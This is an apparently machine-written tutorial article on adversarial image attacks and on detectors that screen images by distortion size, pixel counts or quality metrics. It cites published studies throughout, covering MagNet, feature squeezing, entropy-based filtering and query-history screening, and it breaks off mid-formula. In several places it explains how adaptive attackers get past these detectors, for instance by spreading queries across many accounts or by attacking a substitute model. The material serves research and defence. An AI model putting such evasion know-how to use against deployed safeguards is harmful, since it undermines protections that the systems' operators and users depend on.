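# Detecting adversarial images by distortion size, pixel counts and image quality, and why such detectors can be bypassed

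## Adversarial images and the ways to measure a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would still label it correctly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are now neural networks that take in a picture's pixels and return a label such as "panda". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel a picture, and for every sample they tried, on every network they studied, they found an altered copy that was hard to tell from the original by eye. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the same puzzle.

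One defence is to train the classifier so that small changes to an image no longer alter its output. Another is to screen images before they reach the classifier, which is left unchanged. A program computes a number from each submitted image, such as an estimate of its distance from an unaltered original, a count of odd-looking pixels or a quality score, and rejects the image if the number is too high. Whether this works depends a good deal on what the number measures.

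### Four distances

Write the original image as a list $x$ of $n$ values between 0 and 1, three per pixel if the image is in colour, and the altered image as $x'$. The perturbation is the difference, $\delta = x' - x$. Four distances turn it into a single number:

$$\|\delta\|_0=\#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\Big(\sum_i\delta_i^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

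L0 counts the changed values, L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L-infinity is the largest single change.

Distortion measurements from different papers are not always comparable. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a colour pixel once if any of its three channels changes, but they note that an earlier attack counts each channel separately. Changing all three channels of one pixel therefore gives an L0 of 1 by the first method and 3 by the second. Papers also use different scales. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019) gives a limit of 8 for several attacks, meaning 8 grey levels out of 255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

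An attack's budget, usually written $\epsilon$, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured by a stated distance. A robust classifier keeps the correct label for every perturbation within the budget, which is hard to achieve. The best networks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) kept 89% accuracy under strong attack on MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) but only 46% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

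### The standard attacks

Tests of detectors often use the same five attacks. All five use the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the classifier's output changes as each value in the image changes. The attacks differ mainly in which measure of distance they keep small, which matters when trying to detect them by the size of the change.

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the simplest. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, take one step:

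$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where $J$ is the loss on which the network trained, $\theta$ its parameters and $y$ the correct label. Almost every value moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, so L-infinity stays at the budget while L0 is close to its maximum. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong.

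Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats that step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and, whenever the result leaves the budget, moves it back to the nearest allowed point (the operation $\Pi$):

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

PGD usually begins from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture from this that other attacks using only gradients will not do much better, though they grant that isolated stronger solutions may exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that PGD is now the usual benchmark.

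The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works. It minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $t$ is the wrong class that the attacker wants. The second term falls as the target class overtakes its rivals. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and a search finds the smallest value that still produces a success. Raising $\kappa$ buys a more confident mistake. There are versions for L2, L0 and L-infinity, and the L0 and L2 versions needed between a half and a tenth of the distortion of the best earlier attacks.

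*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also aims for a perturbation with a small L2 norm. It starts from a linear classifier $f(x)=w^Tx+b$, for which the shortest step to the decision boundary is exactly $-f(x)\,w/\|w\|_2^2$. For a real network, it approximates the classifier by a linear one at the current point, takes that step, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, the perturbation's L2 norm averaged 0.0019 times that of the image, compared with 0.047 for FGSM. The comparison slightly disadvantages FGSM, which used one $\epsilon$ for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

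The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) keeps L0 small by changing few pixels. At each step, it ranks pairs of pixels by how much changing them raises the target class's score and lowers the others, then alters the best pair. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), the attack produced the chosen wrong label in 97% of attempts on MNIST while changing an average of 4.02% of the input values, or about 32 pixels per digit. Those pixels may change a great deal. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that DeepFool instead makes faint changes that can spread across many pixels.

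### Measures borrowed from image quality

People who build compression and restoration software have long needed to know how much worse a processed picture looks than its source, and detector designers have borrowed their tools. The oldest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\delta_i^2,\qquad \mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{R^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

with $R$ the range of a pixel value, here 1. A higher PSNR means a closer match. Since the mean squared error is just the squared L2 distance divided by $n$, PSNR carries no information beyond L2 once the image size is fixed. Szegedy and colleagues' root-mean-square distortion, $\|\delta\|_2/\sqrt{n}$, is the same quantity once more. Their average of 0.0065 over 64 photographs corresponds to a PSNR of about 43.7 dB.

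Both treat each pixel on its own, and human vision does not. Blurring is the stock example of a change that people notice at once and that L2 barely registers, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, remind their readers. The structural similarity index, SSIM, tries to do better by comparing small windows of the two images:

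$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x')=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, and $\sigma_{xx'}$ is the covariance between the two windows. The constants, usually set to $C_1=(0.01R)^2$ and $C_2=(0.03R)^2$, keep the denominator from getting too close to zero in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1, and an image's score is the average over its windows. With both constants at zero, the formula becomes the universal quality index, which Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023) apply to adversarial images, among other measures, in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*.

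LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares a neural network's internal responses to the two images. *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes the calculation roughly as follows. Both images pass through a network already trained to classify photographs. At several layers, the program takes the network's activations (the outputs of its internal units), multiplies each channel by a learned weight, and measures the difference between the two images' results. It averages that difference over all positions in the image and adds up the layers. Identical images score zero. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements. They gathered 484,000 judgements by asking people which of two distorted patches looked closer to the original. Network features matched these judgements far better than PSNR or SSIM did.

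Goodfellow and colleagues had already objected in 2014 to using network features as a stand-in for perceived distance. They argued that if a network puts two pictures that no person can tell apart into different classes, its internal representation has placed them far apart. LPIPS may therefore give a high score to an adversarial change that a viewer can't see. That would be useful for detection, but it would make LPIPS a worse measure of what people notice.

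### Two edits with nearly the same L2

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for photograph classifiers, has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 channel values. Suppose one edit changes every channel value by a single grey level (1/255), and another turns one black pixel white and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Measure | Every value changed by one grey level | One black pixel turned white |
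|---|---|---|
| L0, in pixels | 50,176 | 1 |
| L0, in channel values | 150,528 | 3 |
| L1 | 590.3 | 3 |
| L2 | 1.52 | 1.73 |
| L-infinity | 0.004 | 1 |
| PSNR | 48.1 dB | 47.0 dB |

The L2 distance is $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255$ for the one-level change and $\sqrt{3}$ for the white pixel. The two edits are practically the same size by L2 and PSNR, but they differ greatly by L0 and L-infinity. A rule that rejects any L-infinity above 0.01 stops the white pixel and passes the one-level change, while a rule that rejects more than 100 altered pixels does the reverse. An attacker can therefore evade either rule by choosing the kind of edit it misses.

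SSIM falls somewhere between, and its result depends on averaging over windows. If the one-level change goes up at half the positions and down at the other half, in no particular pattern, SSIM drops to about 0.983 in a flat area and hardly moves in a textured one. The white pixel on a black background lowers the score to about 0.02 in every 8 by 8 pixel window that contains it. But only 64 of the 47,089 possible windows contain it, so the average stays near 0.999. The white pixel is obvious on a map of the window scores, but someone who looks only at the average will miss it.

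Carlini and Wagner report that they could give a photograph any label they wanted by flipping the lowest bit of each pixel, which is a change of one grey level. The average changes they measured were slightly larger. Against Inception v3, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, the mean L-infinity was 0.004 when any wrong label would do, 0.006 for a random target and 0.01 for the least likely label, or about one to two and a half grey levels. Their L0 attack changed an average of 48 of the roughly 89,000 pixels to get any wrong label, and 5,200 to get the least likely one.

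All four distances ignore the signs of the changes. Brightening the whole picture by one level is harmless, yet it has the same L0, L1, L2, L-infinity and PSNR as an FGSM attack with $\epsilon = 1/255$. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the output shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For the image above, that shift is 590 times $m$. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 1.5 times the root-mean-square weight. The attack works because it matches the signs of its changes to the classifier's weights.

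One of Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifiers misclassified every training image after adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.065. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, more than four times larger, produced an error rate of only 4.3%. A large change can therefore do less harm than a small one, which limits detectors that rely on size alone.

Puccetti and colleagues checked how well the usual distances predict whether a detector will notice an attack. They made 18,062 adversarial images with ten attacks and tested two published detectors on them. An image from DeepFool and one from an iterated form of FGSM had L2 distances of 10.717 and 10.728 and near-identical values on the other three distances, yet both detectors caught the FGSM image and missed the DeepFool one. These results show that a detector can catch one image and miss another at nearly the same distance.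 The pair was hand-picked, though, and both changes are large enough for anyone to see, since an L2 distance of 10.7 on a 32 by 32 image means a PSNR of about 14 dB.

The same authors then trained a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, to predict a detector's verdict from one measure at a time. It was right 83% or 84% of the time using L1, 70% to 73% using L0, and 85% to 88% using a variant of PSNR. Combining measures raised the figure to about 94%. All the images were derived from the first 100 in one test set, so the percentages may not carry over to other pictures. The ordering makes sense, though, because L0 ignores how strong each change is and L-infinity ignores how many changes there are.

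### The missing original

All the measures so far are full-reference metrics, which score an image against its undistorted source. A no-reference metric scores an image by itself. Researchers can report the L2 distance of an attack because they made the altered image $x'$ from the original $x$. A deployed detector receives only the submitted image, so it cannot subtract $x$ from $x'$. It also cannot identify $x$ by its closeness to $x'$, because an enormous number of other possible images lie within an L2 distance of 1.5 of any submitted image.

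A detector that doesn't have the original image can work in three ways. It can estimate the original, for instance by cleaning up the submitted image, and measure the distance between the two, but this distance also includes errors in the estimate. It can use a no-reference metric or a pixel count to look for traces of the perturbation, such as isolated extreme pixels or unnatural noise. Or it can compare the image with stored inputs, which helps only if they include the original or a close variant.

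MagNet, one of the two detectors in Puccetti and colleagues' tests, computes a "reformed" version of the input and measures how far the input is from it. The other, from *Feature Squeezing* (2017), simplifies the image in several ways and measures how much the classifier's predictions change, rather than how much the image changes.

Both have the same form. A detector computes a score $s(x)$ from the submitted image, with higher scores being more suspicious, and rejects the image if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The choice of score determines how well the detector can separate adversarial images from clean ones. Designers commonly set the threshold so that the detector rejects only a small share of clean images.

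A detector can be tested on standard or adaptive attacks. Standard attacks are designed to fool the classifier without accounting for any detector. FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and JSMA are all standard attacks in their usual form. An adaptive attack is designed to fool the classifier and get past the detector at the same time.

A defence can work well against existing attacks and still fail against new ones. Defensive distillation, which retrains a classifier on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on 100% of images. Distillation had made the network's raw scores about a hundred times larger, which caused the gradients to round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so several of the older attacks failed to find adversarial images that still existed. Detection rates on standard attacks can be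 misleading in the same way, because those attacks aren't designed to keep the detector's score low. An attacker who knows how the score is computed can add it to the quantities the attack minimises.

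## Estimating the distortion when the original is missing

Without the original $x$, a detector can only measure how far the submitted image $x'$ is from a substitute for $x$. Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) observe in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* that a defender who could recover the original would detect adversarial images immediately, but that recovering it is very hard without knowing what noise the attacker added. Designers therefore use rougher substitutes, and their choice affects what the score measures and which attacks the detector catches.

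### Distance from a reconstruction

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) replaces the missing original with the output of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It trains the autoencoder only on clean images, relying on a common conjecture that images of one kind, such as handwritten digits, fill only a thin region of the space of possible images, called a manifold. An MNIST digit is a list of 784 values, but the manifold might have, for example, only 10 or 50 dimensions (*Security Matters*, 2018). An autoencoder trained only on clean digits should output something close to a clean digit even when given an altered one. The altered digit should then lie further from its reconstruction than a clean digit does from its own.

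The detector passes the submitted image through the autoencoder $AE$ and computes

$$s(x')=\|AE(x')-x'\|_p,$$

with $p$ equal to 1 or 2. The designer sets the threshold on a validation set of clean images. Neither the training nor the threshold requires any adversarial images, so the design isn't tied to a particular attack.

The score is easy to mistake for an estimate of the perturbation. Write $e=AE(x')-x$ for the autoencoder's own error, measured against the true original. Then

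$$AE(x')-x'=e-\delta,\qquad \big|\,\|e\|-\|\delta\|\,\big|\;\le\; s(x')\;\le\;\|e\|+\|\delta\|.$$

For a clean image, the perturbation $\delta$ is zero, so the score comes entirely from the autoencoder's error. For an adversarial image, the score combines the perturbation and the autoencoder's error, and the detector cannot separate them. It can detect the perturbation only if $\delta$ is large compared with how much the autoencoder's error varies across clean images.

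Suppose an autoencoder reproduces CIFAR-10 photographs with a root-mean-square error of 0.03, or about 8 grey levels. With 3,072 values per image, that is an L2 distance of 1.66. The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack in *Feature Squeezing* needed an average L2 distance of only 0.29 on the same dataset. If the autoencoder removes the perturbation completely and its own error points in an unrelated direction, the two distances combine like the short sides of a right triangle, giving $\sqrt{1.66^2+0.29^2}\approx 1.69$. The attack therefore raises the measured distance by only 1.5%. That distance will vary far more among clean photographs, since gravel is harder to reproduce than clear sky. JSMA, whose changes averaged 4.95 in the same tests, would more than triple it.

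*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also states that simple reconstruction error works only when the perturbation is large. A more accurate autoencoder doesn't necessarily help, because one that copied every input exactly, perturbation included, would give every image a reconstruction error of zero. The detector needs an autoencoder that reproduces clean images well and perturbations badly, but training on clean images directly rewards only the first. *Security Matters* adds that an input with a low reconstruction error may still lie far from the clean images.

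MagNet has two further parts to deal with small perturbations. One is a "reformer", which passes each accepted image through an autoencoder before classification, in the hope of moving it back to a region where the classifier gets it right. The other is a detector that compares the classifier's predictions for the image and for its reconstruction. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes its score as a Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ are:

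$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q).$$

A temperature setting softens the probabilities before the comparison, so that they aren't all close to 0 or 1. Meng and Chen found this detector more sensitive to powerful attacks than one based on reconstruction error.

On MNIST, the complete system classified more than 99% of adversarial digits correctly for nine of the ten attacks tested. The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the defence. MNIST is also an easy test for a distance-based detector, because attacks on it need large perturbations. In the *Feature Squeezing* experiments, the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack changed MNIST values by a root-mean-square average of about 0.10 and CIFAR-10 values by about 0.005, a factor of roughly 20. Liang and colleagues show a digit for which FGSM needed at least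 50 times the strength that was enough for a colour photograph.

Meng and Chen also report what happened when the attacker knew MagNet's parameters. They ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against the classifier and reformer together, and every image it produced fooled the reformer. To counter this, they trained several different autoencoders and chose among them at random for each run. This raised accuracy on Carlini-Wagner images from 0 to 80%, provided the attacker could not predict the choice. The defence therefore depends on keeping the choice secret, which they compare to keeping the key of a cipher secret. Independent researchers have since bypassed MagNet.

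### Two reconstructions of the same scan

A designer could replace the L2 distance with an image quality metric in the hope of separating clean and altered images better. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) tried this on medical scans in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*. They studied image reconstruction rather than classification, so a successful attack produces a wrong picture instead of a wrong label. The defender has much the same problem of deciding from one input, without a clean copy, whether someone has altered it.

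An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, and software converts them into a picture. Many hospitals' scanners record fewer measurements than a full picture needs, to save time, so the software has to fill in what is missing. A classical method for this is total variation minimisation, which solves

$$\min_x\;\tfrac12\|z-\Phi x\|_2^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x).$$

Here $z$ is the recorded data, $\Phi$ converts a picture into measurements, and TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting picture agrees with the data and has as little variation as possible that the data don't explain. Neural networks now produce better-looking pictures, but they sometimes add or remove details.

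The attack in Buğday and colleagues' study deliberately causes such an error. It adds at most $10^{-6}$ to each measurement and adjusts these additions over 150 steps so that the network's reconstruction contains a short white line in the middle but is otherwise unchanged. When a plain inverse Fourier transform converted the clean and altered data to pictures, the two matched closely, with average PSNRs of 50 to 62 dB across the datasets. The networks' reconstructions from the same data matched less closely, at 26 to 42 dB.

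Those figures compare the attacked scan with its clean original, which a hospital wouldn't have. For the detection test, the researchers compared each network's picture with a total-variation reconstruction of the same data. They expected total variation, a classical method, to be stable, so an invented detail would make the two pictures differ more. They measured the difference with PSNR, SSIM and NRMSE (the root-mean-square error divided by a measure of the reference image's size), on knee and brain scans with two networks.

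For every metric, the values for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost entirely. One combination, SSIM on brain scans with a network called UNet, had an unusual peak near 0.10, but the others didn't, and the overlap was still too great for a reliable threshold. The attack also did the most damage on this combination, where the average SSIM between UNet's clean and attacked reconstructions was only 0.68. The peak may therefore come from scans that the attack had badly distorted.

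The attack didn't use the total-variation reconstruction or try to keep these metrics normal. The likely explanation is that the two methods already disagree on clean scans, and a short line adds little to an average over the whole picture. The same arithmetic limits MagNet. Buğday and colleagues' evidence is a comparison of histograms. They assume that total variation resists small perturbations better than a network does, though they note that earlier studies disagree on this. If total variation also responded to the attack, the comparison would be even weaker.

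### Comparing predictions instead of pixels

A perturbation too faint for a distance to register can still change the classifier's output a great deal, which is what the detector in *Feature Squeezing* looks for. If $g$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities and $q_1, q_2, \dots$ are the simplifying operations, or squeezers, the score is the largest change that any of them causes:

$$s(x')=\max_k\; D\big(g(x'),\,g(q_k(x'))\big),$$

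where $D$ is a distance between two lists of probabilities. For this to work, squeezing has to undo most adversarial changes and leave the classifier's predictions on clean images mostly alone.

One squeezer reduces the number of colour levels. To keep $i$ bits per channel, it multiplies each value by $2^i-1$, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by $2^i-1$. Another is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. A third, non-local smoothing, searches a wider area for patches that resemble the current one and averages them.

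The experiments first measured how often a squeezer restored the correct label. The following results are for CIFAR-10, with 100 starting images per attack. For attacks that need a target, the target is the next class in the list.

| Images | No squeezing | 4-bit colour | 2×2 median | Non-local smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 15% | 21% | 38% | 27% |
| Iterated FGSM | 8% | 29% | 56% | 46% |
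| DeepFool | 2% | 72% | 83% | 76% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0% | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0% | 7% | 88% | 11% |
| JSMA | 0% | 23% | 84% | 44% |
| Clean test images | 94.8% | 93.1% | 89.3% | 91.2% |

The attacks that look for the smallest L2 perturbation were among the easiest to undo, although one would expect them to be among the hardest based on reconstruction distance. The L0 attacks show why a designer needs several squeezers. They make a few pixels very different from their neighbours, so a median filter removes the changes, but rounding to 16 levels leaves black and white pixels unchanged.

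Rounding doesn't reliably remove even faint changes. Four-bit colour has levels about 0.067 apart. The FGSM images had changes of 0.016, so most altered values round to the same level as before. But if the original values are evenly spread, about 24% of them cross a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.067. The average shift is still 0.016, but rounding has concentrated the perturbation in fewer values and added noise to it. MNIST is different because most pixels are nearly black or white, so rounding to one bit erases any change that doesn't push a pixel past 0.5. One-bit rounding restored the correct label for 92% of FGSM digits with changes of about 0.3, but for none of the Carlini-Wagner L0 digits.

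With several squeezers combined, the detector caught 98% of adversarial images from eleven standard attacks on MNIST, and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at a false-positive rate of about 5%. The false-positive rate may not be lower because squeezing also changes the labels of some clean images. In the clean row of the table, a 2×2 median filter reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 percentage points, so it must change the label of at least 5.5% of the clean images.

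A large score means that the classifier's prediction changes a lot under these particular operations. A confusing but genuine photograph can score high, and an adversarial image with a stable wrong label can score low. "Feature Squeezing" also warns against using a squeezer alone, as a filter in front of the classifier. An attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, which looks like plain grey, and one-bit rounding would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wanted. The full detector would expose that trick by comparing the predictions before and after rounding, but independent attacks have since bypassed it too.

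### Adjusting the clean-up to the image

A fixed amount of simplification suits some images better than others. When Liang and colleagues reduced images to two levels per channel, the setting worked well on MNIST, but on ImageNet only 57.5% of the images it flagged were adversarial. Six levels gave the best overall result on ImageNet and detected just 7% of adversarial digits. Their detector therefore chooses the setting from the image's entropy,

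$$H=-\sum_{i=0}^{255}p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels with grey level $i$. Colour images take the average over their three channels. A picture with few grey levels has a low entropy, and a detailed photograph has a high one.

The filter reduces the image to two levels if its entropy is below 4, four levels if it is between 4 and 5, and six if it is above 5. Above 5, it also smooths the image by replacing each pixel with an average over a cross-shaped area 7 pixels wide. To limit blurring, it then chooses, for each pixel, whichever of the smoothed and unsmoothed values is closer to the submitted one. The classifier labels both the submitted image and the filtered copy, and the detector rejects the image if the labels differ. The final score has no numerical threshold because it can only be "same" or "different", but the entropy limits and the number of levels similarly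 affect which images are rejected. Liang and colleagues chose these settings using only FGSM images.

The detector caught 95.0% of 21,673 adversarial images made with FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, and wrongly rejected 461 of 21,673 clean images, or 2.13%. If each test had as many clean images as adversarial ones, as the totals suggest, the false-positive rate was about 1% in most of the tests on MNIST digits but between 5% and 9% in the FGSM and DeepFool tests on ImageNet photographs. The clean count also includes the same pictures several times, because tests with different attack settings reused them.

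Some errors came from images that were hard to classify even before filtering. GoogLeNet labelled one clean picture of mixed fruit "pineapple" with only 19.55% confidence. It labelled the filtered version "lemon", so the detector rejected the clean picture as adversarial.

Larger perturbations were harder to detect. When FGSM's budget on ImageNet rose from 1/255 to 2/255, the detection rate against GoogLeNet fell from 89.6% to 78.9%. The filter is tuned to remove faint changes, and if enough of a stronger change survives, the image and its filtered copy receive the same wrong label. A MagNet-style distance, by contrast, is most likely to miss the faintest changes. Liang and colleagues leave JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack out of their evaluation, saying that filtering can hardly reduce such heavy changes without damaging the picture.

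They also tested an attacker who knows the filter. They modified the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to search for an image that fools the classifier and keeps the same label after filtering, and ran it on 1,000 MNIST digits. The search found such an image for 67.37% of the digits, whereas the ordinary attack had got past the detector on only about 1%.

Liang and colleagues present this as progress because earlier detectors had failed against nearly every adaptive attack. The comparison favours their design in two ways. The test used digits, the easier dataset for most of these methods, and rounding to two levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search gets little guidance on how to change the filtered label. The 32.63% is the share of digits on which one search failed, and a better search might find evading images for many of them. Even without a better search, an informed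 attacker evades the detector about two times out of three, so it offers weak protection.

### Comparing an image with earlier submissions

A company that runs a classifier as an online service can also compare a new image with those it has already received. *Feature Squeezing* points out that an operator who can recognise an attacker's failed attempts may be able to identify the client and block it before an attempt succeeds.

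Attackers who cannot see inside a classifier often have to make many such attempts. The ZOO attack estimates the gradient by finite differences, slightly changing one value in the image at a time and observing the effect on the classifier's scores. With two queries per value, a full gradient for one CIFAR-10 image takes 6,144 queries, nearly all of them indistinguishable by eye. The boundary attack and HopSkipJump need only the predicted label. They start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (2024), ran the boundary attack for up to 5,000 iterations.

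A detector can store past submissions and score the newest one, $x'_t$, by its distance from the closest of them:

$$s(x'_t)=-\min_{j<t} d(x'_t,x'_j).$$

The minus sign makes a closer match more suspicious. A more cautious version averages the distances to several of the nearest stored images, so that a customer who uploads the same photograph twice doesn't trigger a rejection. The distance $d$ usually has to compare image summaries instead of raw pixels, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 distance without visibly changing it.

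This score doesn't depend on whether a submission is adversarial. An attacker's early queries may reveal the search even if they all receive correct labels, while a finished adversarial image scores low if nothing similar preceded it. Small steps put the attacker at a disadvantage because they produce the closest matches. False positives come from ordinary customers who send near-copies, such as successive frames from a video.

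The method detects the search for an adversarial image, so it can't detect an attacker who searches elsewhere. If the attacker has a copy of the classifier, they can run Carlini-Wagner on their own computer and submit only the result. An attacker without a copy can train a substitute and attack that, since adversarial images made for one network often fool another. Attackers can also spread queries over many accounts if the service keeps a separate history for each. Researchers have also bypassed detectors of this type by changing how the queries vary.

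### If the true distances were available

A better estimate of the original might overcome the weaknesses of reconstructions and squeezers. Puccetti and colleagues' 2023 study offers some evidence on this, because their random forest predicted the verdicts of MagNet and feature squeezing from distances to the true originals. They ran ten attacks in 222 configurations and measured each perturbation with the four distances and eight quality metrics.

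The forest can show how much of a detector's behaviour is predictable from the measured perturbation. With all four distances, it correctly predicted MagNet's verdict for 91.2% of images and feature squeezing's for 91.5%. With the eight quality metrics instead, it reached 93.6% and 94.9%. The forest can't itself detect adversarial images, because it needs the original image as an input and was trained only on adversarial images, so it can't tell them from clean ones.

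Those figures probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers used 66% of the images for training and the rest for testing, and don't mention keeping variants of the same picture in the same set. With 222 configurations and only 100 starting pictures, many test images must have had a near-duplicate in the training data.

The forest did much worse on attacks withheld entirely from training. On Carlini-Wagner L2 images, its accuracy was 40.4% for MagNet and 31.9% for feature squeezing, both worse than random guessing. It did well on some other withheld attacks, with 93.2% and 95.9% on the elastic-net attack, a relative of Carlini-Wagner that also penalises L1. However, these two attacks also produced another pair of images with nearly equal distances but opposite detection results. Both images had an L2 distance of about 33.87, far too large for a subtle attack, yet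 both detectors caught the Carlini-Wagner image and missed the elastic-net one.

Puccetti and colleagues (2024) report how often each detector caught each of twelve attacks, with both detectors set to reject about 2% of clean images. Some of their results follow. The settings are the ranges of the parameters they tried.

| Attack | Main setting | Caught by MagNet | Caught by feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|
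| PGD | budget 0.01 to 10 | 99% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | confidence 1 to 50 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Iterated FGSM | budget 0.001 to 0.1 | 63% | 65% |
| HopSkipJump | up to 300 iterations | 23% | 12% |
| Elastic-net | confidence 0 to 50 | 10% | 2.3% |
| FGSM | budget 0.001 to 0.01 | 5.7% | 4% |
| DeepFool | up to 300 iterations | 3.1% | 3.8% |

Both detectors caught DeepFool images only slightly more often than they rejected clean ones. The high detection rates for PGD are weaker evidence than they seem, because PGD's budgets were far larger than FGSM's. The reported distances suggest that pixel values run from 0 to 1, in which case a budget of 10 imposes no limit. Testing only on PGD at these settings would make either detector look nearly perfect.

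These rates may also explain why the 2023 forest failed on Carlini-Wagner. MagNet caught most Carlini-Wagner images but fewer than a quarter of those from nine of the other eleven attacks. If the earlier images were similar, a forest trained without Carlini-Wagner would have learned to predict a miss at distances where MagNet caught Carlini-Wagner images.

Accuracy can make a predictor look better than it is when one verdict is much more common. Always answering "missed", for example, would be right for 90% of the elastic-net images. The 2024 study therefore scored its predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for a predictor that has learned nothing useful. The researchers trained on one attack at a time and tested on each of the others. On the classifier from the 2023 study, predictors trained on either the boundary attack or HopSkipJump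 worked fairly well on the other, scoring 0.64 and 0.70. Most other pairs scored below 0.3, and several relationships between attacks changed on a second classifier.

They had hoped to group attacks by their perturbations, so that a designer could test a detector on one attack from each group. They concluded that the measurements don't justify leaving any attack out of the tests.

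## Counting altered or unusual pixels

A detector can't count altered pixels without the original image, because it can't tell from a blue value of 0.96 that the value used to be 0.62. It can only count pixels that look unusual, either because they stand out from their neighbours or because their values are rare in photographs. The count is useful if attacks produce such pixels and cameras rarely do.

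### AEPECKER

*Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents AEPECKER, a detector built on the expectation that attacks that keep L0 small have to change their few pixels a lot, and that those pixels tend to be scattered across the image. In one example, a pixel's red, green and blue values go from 0.32, 0.56 and 0.62 to 0.33, 0.55 and 0.96. Only the blue value changes much, so the detector examines each channel separately.

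It first stretches the image's values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. It then marks a channel value $v$ if

$$v<\alpha\quad\text{or}\quad\big(v>\beta\ \text{ and at least one of the pixel's other two channels is}\le\gamma\big),$$

with $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=0.8$ and $\gamma=0.7$. The condition on $\gamma$ exempts bright, pale areas such as the sky. Next, the detector unmarks any connected region above a set size, since altered pixels rarely form one. The recommended size for the inpainting method is three to ten pixels. Inpainting then replaces the remaining marked values with estimates from their surroundings.

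A simpler detector would count the marks. AEPECKER instead passes the submitted and inpainted images through a Siamese network, which is two copies of one network with the same weights. The score is the distance $D$ between their outputs. Training minimises

$$(1-Y)\,\tfrac12 D^2+Y\,\tfrac12\max(0,\,m-D)^2,$$

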